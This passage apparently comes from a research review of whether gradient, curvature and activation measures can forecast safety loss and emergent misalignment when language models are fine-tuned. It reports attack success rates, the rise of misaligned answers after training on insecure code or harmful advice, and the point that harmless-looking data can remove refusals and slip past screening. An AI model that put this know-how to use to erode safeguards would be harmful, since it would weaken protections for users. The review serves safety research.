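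Their experiments do not close that gap. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses and found that a few directions account for most of the safety curvature, consistent with the first requirement. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
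|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
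| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Each fine-tuned model's overlap score measures how far its weights moved in the directions where the safety loss curves most. When all the weights were trained, the score was much higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for the summaries, random instructions and maths problems. With LoRA there was no such clear relationship. The curvature-based score also missed the danger of the 100 instructions selected by gradient matching with He and colleagues' filter, a first-order method. Training all of Llama's weights on those instructions gave a rating of 3.70, against 1.76 for random instructions.

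The score requires the weight changes from a finished run, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. They did not measure γ, because it required too much computation, so the claim that curvature steers training into the sensitive directions remains untested. Training also did not always cause harm, as Llama's rating did not rise after LoRA training on the summaries or the maths problems.

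Measurements suggest a forecast that included curvature would also go out of date. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked safety curvature through training in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Safety training had reduced it roughly a hundredfold in most layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment lies in sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer. Some of this change may result from lost refusals rather than cause them, because Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from the gradients of refusals, which are small when the model refuses confidently and grow when it becomes less sure.

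### Conflict during training and the final result

Work on multi-task learning suggests that cosines may not be enough for a forecast even if a developer keeps them up to date by measuring them throughout a pilot run. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained image classifiers on one target task together with randomly chosen others, in groups of 2 to 20 tasks. During training, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the whole group's gradient. A lower cosine was associated with worse training by several measures. For example, the loss rose more steeply around the final weights, and the gradients of individual examples varied more.

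But the cosine had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the target was telling kinds of fish apart, the group with the lowest cosine produced the highest accuracy. The other measures did no better at explaining which tasks gained from joint training. Compared with a separate model for each task, a joint model was 3.5 percentage points more accurate on fish and 8.8 points less accurate on fruit and vegetables, yet its loss surface was sharper for both. These accuracy differences appeared within a few passes through the data, between models with the same training loss.

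The first-order formula predicts the loss on the examples used to compute the gradients. The model's behaviour on new examples also depends on which solution training finds, because different solutions can fit the training data equally well. Cosines helped predict performance on new examples in the GradSim study, but the languages shared one set of labels. The image tasks each had their own labels, which is arguably closer to the case of honesty and caution. Mueller and colleagues also trained directly on the target task, so their result is only indirect evidence about behaviour that the training data does not cover.

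In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) give an extreme example of gradients that agree even though the model doesn't learn what was intended. They trained very small transformers to judge whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. In a chosen share of the training examples, checking whether the largest number is odd or even also gives the right answer. They compared the gradients from examples where this shortcut works and examples where it fails. A run counted as a success only if the model correctly answered all 2,048 test examples, on which the shortcut always fails.

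When the shortcut worked in half of the training examples, the conflict resolved in 28 of 30 runs of a two-layer model and the average cosine ended at 0.12, but none of the runs learned the rule. When the shortcut worked in 90% of examples, 23 of 30 runs learned the rule, although the average final cosine was lower, at −0.08. A shortcut that works half the time is no better than guessing, so the models in the first case may have memorised individual training examples, which would end the conflict without teaching the rule.

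The cosine was still informative in four other settings, where Chou and Hoang found that some runs succeeded and others failed. In each, the successful runs ended with a higher average cosine, for instance −0.09 against −0.81. But these averages were measured at the end of training. Early on, there was nearly total conflict in every setting, with average minimum cosines between −0.98 and −1, so a developer who took a snapshot then could not have told the successful runs from the failed ones.

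Chou and Hoang explain the successes by the length of the gradients, which cosine similarity ignores. Once the model has mastered the examples where the shortcut works, the gradients from those examples shrink almost to nothing. In the 90% setting, the gradient from the remaining examples ended up about 17 times as long, and Chou and Hoang suggest that this imbalance pushes a large enough model to learn the real rule.

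Gradient length can also be a poor guide to how much a task will improve. The first-order formula predicts that training on a task lowers its own loss by h times the squared length of its gradient, so the tasks with the longest gradients should improve most. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with gains in reward as they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions together. The squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, but programming was among the tasks that improved least. In a second experiment with three mathematics datasets, basic arithmetic had a squared gradient length up to 33 times that of the others, but it improved least in the second half of training.

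Within a single task, longer gradients tended to accompany larger gains. To test whether this also held across tasks, Wu and colleagues trained more often on the tasks with longer gradients. In five of six comparisons, average accuracy was lower than when tasks were sampled equally. They could not find out why some tasks had longer gradients than others. Sampling noise may contribute, since it adds to the squared length of an estimated gradient without helping the model learn. Any forecast that uses dot products between tasks' gradients has the same problem, because a long gradient makes the product larger whether or not its length reflects something the model can learn.

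### Uncertainty before a run

*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) proposes a limit on the accuracy of every forecast made before training. Two runs with the same model, data and settings can end differently because the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples are random. A forecast cannot account for this randomness in advance. The best forecast is therefore the average result, and its expected squared error is the variance between runs.

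Watching the beginning of a run reduces this error. Luo and colleagues divide the error after c steps into two parts:

expected squared error = floor + reducible part

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the whole run, for instance because the final test is noisy. Under certain assumptions about how training settles, the reducible part can shrink no faster than K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the optimiser. At that rate, halving it takes twice as many steps if α is 1 and 16 times as many if α is 0.25.

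These estimates come from 1,500 runs for each task and trial length. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the uncertainty disappeared almost at once, so information from before training was nearly sufficient. For school mathematics problems, it lasted much longer, and short trials gave unreliable predictions. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, much of the uncertainty remained, and longer trials hardly reduced it.

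The bound concerns long trials and places no specific limit on a forecast made at step zero. Luo and colleagues also studied performance on the task in the training data, so their results do not show whether transfer between values would behave like the film reviews or like the mathematics problems. If it behaved like the mathematics problems, no better way of comparing the initial gradients would make up for the missing information.

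*TuneAhead* (2026) describes a forecasting method that uses a short trial run. One of its inputs is the average cosine between each step's gradient and the next. In terms of the two-weight example, this measures how quickly the gradient turns. A low value can mean that the data contains contradictory lessons, while a high value tends to accompany faster training and higher final accuracy. But this input covers only the gradients of the training data, and a forecast of side effects would also have to track the gradient of the other task.

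The model's history may matter too. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues that a long early phase of training gives a model its dominant behaviour, and that later alignment training moves it only a short distance from there. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to pull the model back. The researchers used the training history to define a direction of return and compared it with the shift in the model's activations. The cosine between them was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. When they blocked movement along this direction, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on the new task.

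On this account, part of the damage comes from drift along a direction set by earlier training, rather than from the new task or its similarity to safety training, so comparing the two gradients could miss it. But the drift is visible after a single update, so someone who knew the direction could expect some loss of safety without following the whole run.

### Why a rough ranking may still help

Defenders of first-order methods reply that fine-tuning moves the weights too little for curvature to matter much. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) measured how far language models' weights moved during fine-tuning on random subsets of a collection of tasks. The average distance was at most 0.25% of the length of the weight vector for full fine-tuning and 0.19% for LoRA. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that a first-order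 estimate of the loss was accurate to within 1% for networks that process graphs and whose weights had moved by less than 10%.

These figures are less reassuring than they seem. Both studies started with a model that had already trained on all the tasks, so further training on some of them had little left to change, unlike training that teaches a model something new. An error that is small relative to the loss can also be large relative to the change in the loss. If a loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, a forecast of no change is off by only about 1%, even though it misses the entire change.

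In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) provide evidence for both sides. They predicted how a model's performance would vary with the parts of the training data it received. In small transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders, the first-order approximation had an average error of only 2.4% of the model's output. Yet their best method, which relies on that approximation, reached rank correlations of just 0.30 and 0.52 with the actual results on two such tasks.

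They also tested the effect of curvature directly. A simpler forecast adds up a fixed contribution to performance from each part of the data. During ordinary training on one of the arithmetic tasks, curvature kept increasing, and this forecast's rank correlation with the results eventually fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed roughly stable under two training methods that keep curvature low. This supports the sceptics' explanation, but it also means that a developer may be able to make a run more predictable by keeping curvature low.

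In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fine-tuning does not always follow its first-order approximation. To keep it closer, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. For a squared-error loss, they prove an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and the approximation. The penalty makes a forecast more reliable, but the bound still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty can stop the model from learning the task well.

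A forecast can also be useful without being accurate if it only has to identify good options. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to choose four worked examples for a prompt about coin flips and to choose which simulated robot tasks to train on together. The table shows each method's rank correlation alongside the results of its choices. Lower loss and higher reward are better.

| Method | Correlation, coin flips | Loss after selection | Correlation, robot tasks | Reward after selection |
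|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 16.3 |
| TRAK, a method based on projected gradients | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 15.8 |
| TracIn | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 16.0 |
| Adding up fixed contributions | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 13.1 |
| Allowing for interactions | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 18.8 |

In the coin-flip test, every improvement in the ranking led to a better choice, and a correlation of 0.43 was enough to bring the loss close to zero. But no weights change in that test, so it is better evidence about the value of rough rankings than about fine-tuning. In the robot tasks, the method with the second-best correlation led to the worst choice, although the rewards varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain.

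An imprecise ranking can be good enough for picking a few good examples from a large set, because many choices would do nearly as well. A developer who wants to avoid harmful side effects may need to find the one value that a run will almost destroy. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, for example, the model lost 79% of its adherence to one value. A ranking with a correlation of 0.5 could easily place that value somewhere in the middle.

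## Is the signal there before training, or only after it?

A developer who wants to forecast whether training will affect another behaviour has the original model, the training data and perhaps some examples of that behaviour, but not the fine-tuned model. Many of the stronger results for gradients rely on the fine-tuned model. Kowal and colleagues, for example, compute influence at its weights, which explains a run that has already happened. If the original model's gradients show the same pattern, developers can also use it to forecast. But training may itself create the pattern. A model that learns in one run to write insecure code and to give malicious advice could end up with similar gradients for both, even if they were not similar before training. To find out, researchers have to compute the same score on the same examples before and after fine-tuning.

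### Insecure code before and after training

Reddy and colleagues did this with the data from the original emergent misalignment experiment, which contains 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They used two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on the insecure examples, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and one on Mistral Small 24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that a separate model judged clearly misaligned. They then scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

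If gradients link the narrow training to the broad harm, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones. They did in the fine-tuned models, with AUCs of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients in the original models, the AUCs were 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The researchers also tested each model with the other model's harmful answers.

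| Model used for gradients | Model that gave the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

With 6,000 examples in each group, random variation among the examples would rarely move an AUC by more than about 0.01, so Qwen's 0.552 is weak but probably real. Mistral's 0.431 is probably real too, but it is below 0.5, so a developer who relied on it would have judged the secure code to be the riskier dataset. Mistral got this result even though the test used harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, which a developer would not have had.

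Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship emerges only after the model has become misaligned. This describes Mistral well but is too strong for Qwen, where half of the final distance from chance was already there at the start.

The figure of 0.247 reflects a different kind of failure, in which the gradients separated the two kinds of code better than they did with Qwen's own answers, but in the wrong order. When fine-tuned Qwen processed Mistral's harmful answers, secure code outscored insecure code in three out of four pairs. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's answers as with Mistral's own. A developer could not have determined from the scores alone which case applied.

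Training could create the signal by changing the model's errors, which the gradient depends on. After a model has learned to write insecure code, its errors are small on insecure examples and larger on secure ones. Training on secure code would then partly undo the earlier run. If that run also made the harmful answers more likely, the gradients of secure code should point away from them. An AUC of 0.865 could therefore arise because secure code pushes the fine-tuned model away from harm, even if insecure code no longer pushes it towards harm. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot distinguish this case from one where insecure code still pushes the model towards harm.

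Larger models showed at most a weak link before training. Reddy and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, none of them fine-tuned on the insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.549 with 3 billion, 0.573 with 7 billion and 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion. Even the 14-billion model ranked the insecure example higher in only 59% of pairs, and the fall at 32 billion gives little reason to expect that size alone would solve the problem.

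### Separating two datasets

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found that the gradients of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the same original model that Reddy and colleagues used, clearly separated 400 insecure-code examples from 400 "educational" ones. In the educational examples, the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. The code in the responses is identical, and only the requests differ. Giordani computed each example's gradient for the final attention projection layer, which has about 26 million weights, and measured the cosine between every pair of gradients. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. The token-by-token losses on the identical code showed a similar split.

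Since only the insecure version causes misalignment, Giordani interprets the matrix as a sign that the two datasets push the model in opposing directions. But he warns that structural differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern.

Giordani centred the values by subtracting column averages, which makes some opposition almost inevitable. Suppose a model has two weights and two datasets have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would have nearly the same effect. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Centring the matrix of cosines instead of the gradients has a similar effect. Centring is a reasonable way to find what distinguishes two datasets, but training also follows the part of the gradient they share.

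The matrix also contains no gradient for broad harm. French and German recipes would probably form two distinct blocks too, and neither would make a model hostile. The educational requests here have distinctive wording, including a note that the code "intentionally contains vulnerabilities", which makes the vulnerabilities less surprising and so changes the model's errors on the same code. Forecasting harm requires comparing both datasets' gradients with a third set, from misaligned answers to unrelated questions, to see which is closer. Reddy and colleagues did this with secure code as the comparison and got the AUC of 0.552 for this model.

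### What the first step predicts

Nadaf made the comparison with the educational data. For each of 195 prompts unrelated to the training data, he took one misaligned and one aligned answer and defined the margin as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. He then calculated the first Adam step that training on each dataset would produce in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and compared its direction with the direction that raises the margin fastest.

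| First step on | Cosine with the direction that raises the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code with educational requests | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

There is some signal before training. In 69% of the 75 groups into which Nadaf sorted the prompts, a step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the educational version. But the difference is only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets share, and a step on harmless chat points further towards misalignment than a step on insecure code. The gradient comparison came out as expected only when the two datasets were almost identical, and a developer using it to choose between a coding dataset and a chat dataset would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

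Training did not confirm even the small difference. After a full pass through the data, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs. Emergent misalignment is weak in this model, so these runs are a poor test of whether the first step predicts it.

The gradient did better at predicting the effect of inoculation prompting, a known way of preventing emergent misalignment. This method adds text to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that earlier researchers used it to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Nadaf found that such a framing weakened the first step's push towards misalignment by slightly more than the difference in that push between insecure and educational code. A scrambled text of the same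 length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not train models to check the result, but the prediction that misalignment would fall agrees with the earlier experiments.

### Forecasting where harm appears

The same first-step calculation was much better at predicting which prompts would change most. Across the 75 groups, its correlation with the actual change in the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80. The relationship appeared by step 20 and hardly changed up to step 375. Nadaf made the calculation in the original model, so it is a true forecast. However, the calculation for insecure code predicted the changes from educational code nearly as well, and vice versa. It therefore mostly measures how easily either kind of fine-tuning changes the answers to each prompt.

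Activations can also predict where harm will appear. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment varies widely, even between versions of the same question. When a Qwen model trained on insecure code was asked about making money quickly, its answers averaged 74 out of 100 for harmlessness with one question format and 97 with another.

Zhang and colleagues used the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the model's answer would be scored after it. They recorded the activations in either the original chat model or the pretrained model behind it, projected them onto 150 random directions, squared the results and used them as inputs to a regression. On questions left out of the fitting, R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explained, was between 0.22 and 0.52. It was 0.39 or higher for models trained on risky financial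 advice and 0.38 or lower for a model trained on insecure code. They report that the regression reduced the typical error by 3 to 7.5 points compared with predicting the average score for every question. In the best case, the error fell from 24.1 to 16.4.

These predictions assume that fine-tuning has already caused some harm. The activations come from before training, but the regression needs a finished model's scores on some of the questions to predict the rest. Its estimate of the average harm comes from those measured scores. R² measures only how well the regression predicts differences between questions, so it would stay the same if every measured and predicted score fell by 20 points. A developer could test a trained model on a few hundred questions and use the method to find other risky ones, but it would not help them decide whether to train the model.

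The model's original activations alone don't determine which questions it will answer worse after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues point out that if they did, fine-tuning one model on different harmful datasets would produce nearly the same pattern of scores each time. It doesn't, so part of the pattern must come from the training data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the activations of training prompts with those of test questions, again before fine-tuning. The more a question's activation overlapped with the main directions among the training prompts, the more its shift during fine-tuning resembled theirs. For the activation at the last token of the prompt, a curve based on this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in resemblance at a middle layer and 26% at the final layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5%. When they averaged activations over all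 the tokens in the prompt, the figures for overlap with the training prompts fell to 25% and 18%. This is closer to a forecast for a particular dataset, but it predicts a change in activations, which may or may not make the answers harmful.

### When misalignment emerges

A weak signal at the start would be less surprising if the harm came from a later stage of training. To study the timing, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code, using two random seeds for nearly every model. At each checkpoint, they had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its completions were significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, and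 three other models met it with one.

For each of those seven runs, they found the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then, relative to the end of training. The table gives two figures for each of the two models that met the standard with both seeds.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|
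| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 and 24 | 75.1% and 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein call this late emergence, but it was not always late in the training run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned after little more than a fifth of its steps. Some drift may also have started earlier, because a checkpoint counted as "safe" if the difference was not statistically significant.

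Harm that emerges late in training is hard to predict from the first-step gradient, because the errors behind that gradient have mostly gone by then. The first gradient mainly reflects how the model's code differs from the training examples. Once the model has learned to write such code, its remaining errors are different, and so is the gradient. If these later gradients cause the broad harm, the first may be unrelated to it, as the result for the original Mistral model suggests.

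But harm could build up from the first step and show in the model's answers only after passing some threshold. A small early signal like Nadaf's would then be useful. On insecure code, his margin rose by 37.4 in the first 20 steps and by only 2.1 more by step 375. It was higher than in the educational runs by 2.9 at step 20 and by 4.5 at step 375. These results favour an early start, but the model hardly became misaligned, and much of the early rise had nothing to do with whether the code's purpose was harmful.

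Whichever account is right, runs that start from the same point can end differently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. The original weights and the data were the same at both learning rates, so a forecast based on the cosine between the initial gradients would have been the same for both.

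Changing only the random seed could also change whether a model's truthfulness declined before or after it learned most of the coding task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was already becoming less truthful soon after step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. With the other, its truthfulness held until after step 20, by which time it had learned the whole task. Llama-3.1-70B had likewise learned 0% of the task before the decline in one run and 93.2% in the other. Schreiber and Goldstein do not know what determines which happens first. A measurement that depends only on the original model and the dataset could not have distinguished a model's two runs.

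First-step gradients may predict misalignment better when the training data is closer to the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. However, many of the test sentences concerned safety and harm, so they partly tested the task itself. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell. Across runs on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, the correlation between loss and alignment was above 0.8 on the original test questions. In the insecure-code runs, by contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between task progress and alignment scores. Reddy and colleagues ran their before-and-after test only on code, where prediction may be harder.

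A developer who wants to skip the first step and measure the gradients just as misalignment begins has no reliable marker yet for when to do so. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, marked by a spike in the size of the gradient. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only one such spike in Qwen2.5-14B, near step 200, and describes it as spurious. The LoRA weights also changed direction sharply at about that step in the first round of harmful training, but not in the later rounds of safe and harmful training. Reddy and colleagues measured the AUC only at the start and end of training, so it is also unknown how long a warm-up run would have to be before the signal appeared.

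### Why an untuned model can still filter data

Reddy and colleagues nevertheless made models harder to attack by filtering Tulu 3 with gradients from a small model that had never trained on it. They suggest that the two tasks differ in difficulty. Insecure code is only indirectly connected to hostile answers about other subjects, and that connection may depend on the model and its stage of training. The Tulu 3 data that weakens refusals may have a more general connection to unsafe responses, which an untuned model's gradients already capture.

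This is plausible. The filter and the later test both targeted unsafe responses, so the distance between them was short. The size comparison also fits. The filter's gradients came from a model about as small as the 0.5-billion-weight model that performed at chance on insecure code, so a model this small evidently has useful gradients for one task but not the other.

However, the two experiments differ in more than the difficulty of the connection. The filter grouped its many unsafe responses into clusters and scored each training example against the nearest cluster, while the code experiment averaged over a small set of answers. They also measured success differently. A filter succeeds if removing the top-ranked fifth of examples makes the trained model safer, which could happen even if the ranking of the rest is little better than random, whereas an AUC counts every pair of examples equally.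 Reddy and colleagues did not remove the insecure examples that an untuned model ranked highest and retrain, so an AUC of 0.552 does not show that such a filter would fail.

To separate some of these possibilities without further training, one could score the 12,000 code examples against the filter's unsafe responses, using the same untuned model and clusters. If the AUC stayed near 0.5, the distance explanation would look stronger. If it rose well above that, the earlier failure would have had more to do with the choice of harmful answers or the scoring method.

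## Does gradient conflict explain why harmless fine-tuning removes refusals?

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can lose much of that behaviour after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows this for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics problems, sentiment classification and code. The paper treats the loss as forgetting, the tendency of a network to get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. The problem is hard to catch because none of these datasets is harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that ordinary data could even be used to attack a company that checks its customers' training data only for explicitly harmful examples.

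Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 steps on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a copy with added DPO safety training, it rose from 0% to 67.0%. The first model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though less sharply, from 68.6 to 55.0.

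If gradient conflict caused the loss of refusals, a developer could predict that loss by comparing the gradients of the new data with those of safety data, and could reduce it by leaving out the new examples whose gradients conflict.

### Where the conflict explanation came from

He, Xia and Henderson proposed in 2024 that a small part of an ordinary dataset causes much of the loss of refusals because its gradients resemble those of harmful examples. Training on such an example would move the weights in much the same direction as training on a harmful answer, even though the text is harmless. Springer and colleagues got results that fit this when they trained all of Llama's weights on examples chosen by gradient matching, but not when they used LoRA.

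In 2025 Guan and colleagues reported that outliers in ordinary data cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Guo and colleagues cite both studies as versions of the conflict explanation, but the two measure different things. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Guan and colleagues' score depends on the size of an example's gradient, adjusted for response length. It doesn't compare that gradient with a safety gradient or a harmful one, so an example can score highly without any gradient conflict.

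### Training on the least conflicting examples

If gradient conflict were necessary for fine-tuning to remove refusals, training on examples with little conflict should leave refusals intact. Guo and colleagues tested this with two sets of 100 Alpaca examples, each ranked lowest for conflict by a different method. They ranked one set by similarity to the gradient of harmful examples, following He and colleagues, and the other by the method of Guan and colleagues. They then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on each set: the released model, one further trained on 256 safety examples, and one further trained on about 10,000. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

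| Extra safety examples | Before | 100 random examples | Lowest 100, He ranking | Lowest 100, Guan ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Under the He ranking, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in all three models, by 9 to 29 percentage points, but every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. The Guan ranking was less consistent. The model with the most safety training did worse after fine-tuning on the low-ranked examples than on random ones. Guo and colleagues don't mention this exception when they write that the ranking shows the same overall trend.

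The exception may be noise, since each figure is an average over only two random seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues report averages for the same three models after training on 100 random examples that differ from those in the table by up to 3.8 points. This makes it hard to interpret both the seven-point gap and the nine-point gap in the other direction for the same model under the He ranking. The gaps of 23 and 29 points are more convincing.

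Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that the results rule out conflict as the primary cause. The table better supports their later conclusion that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it. They also write that the most conflicting examples do comparable damage, but they give no figures for those examples, so the comparison covers only the lower end of the range of conflict.

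The conflict comparison also used harsh training. With LoRA, which was gentler, 100 random Alpaca examples produced attack success rates of only 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% in the three models. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison under these conditions, where conflicting examples would have had more room to raise attack success above the rates from random examples.

Wang and colleagues did use LoRA, and both rankings did worse in their tests. They scored the examples in Alpaca and in Dolly, a similar dataset, and took five groups of 1,000 from each, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group. If a score works, attack success should fall from each group to the next. Across three models and two datasets, this happened in one of six cases with the gradient score of He and colleagues, and in none with the score of Guan and colleagues.

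This standard is demanding, because one swap between neighbouring groups is enough to fail it. But the scores also did badly at the easier task of separating the top group from the bottom one. For each score, training on the top group did more damage than training on the bottom group in only three of six cases. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Dolly examples ranked most dangerous by the He score, attack success was 3.5%, the lowest of the five groups.

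However, a different measurement in the same study suggests that direction matters. Wang and colleagues compared how the weights moved during ordinary fine-tuning with the total weight change from two other runs, one trained on harmful answers and one on safety preferences. The weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved either way along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, refusals held up fairly well during most of this drift, then collapsed quickly.

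Wang and colleagues therefore scored each example by how much more its update pointed in the harmful direction than in the safe one. Attack success followed the order the scores predicted in 10 of 12 settings. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, it ranged from 71.3% in the highest-scoring group to 2.6% in the lowest-scoring. The score would be hard to use as a forecast because some of its gradients come from checkpoints in pilot fine-tuning runs, chosen where safety was changing quickly. In some settings, they switched to another checkpoint when the first ranked the examples poorly. With gradients from less sensitive points, attack success in the highest-scoring group was only 38.4%.

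### A route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In their account, the model forms an internal representation of harm, and a few directions in the last layers turn it into a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the representation mostly intact but disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal.

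Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix. In the original model, the strongest direction in each part of the network held on average 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This concentration is what they mean by a low-rank route. After fine-tuning, the curvature in part of the last layer rose elevenfold for refusals but only by a factor of 1.2 for science questions, so the increase was largely specific to refusals.

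They also converted the activations at each layer into word predictions, to see whether these favoured refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers. But the compliance signal now appeared earlier and grew stronger, so it exceeded the refusal signal at the output.

Guo and colleagues tested cause and effect with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it processes the same prompt. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the model computes its next word directly from that activation, so replacing it almost guarantees the safe model's output in any case.

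The weaker effect of patches at earlier layers is better evidence that fine-tuning also damaged later layers. If the damage were all in the early layers, restoring a middle layer's activation should have repaired the refusal, but the later layers largely undid the repair. This evidence is not conclusive, because Guo and colleagues replaced the activation at only one position in the text, and later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at all the others.

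Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 extra examples. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had kept its representation of harm, since it can't learn anything about safety from a fixed phrase. But almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal. Ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, so a comparison with such a model would strengthen the inference.

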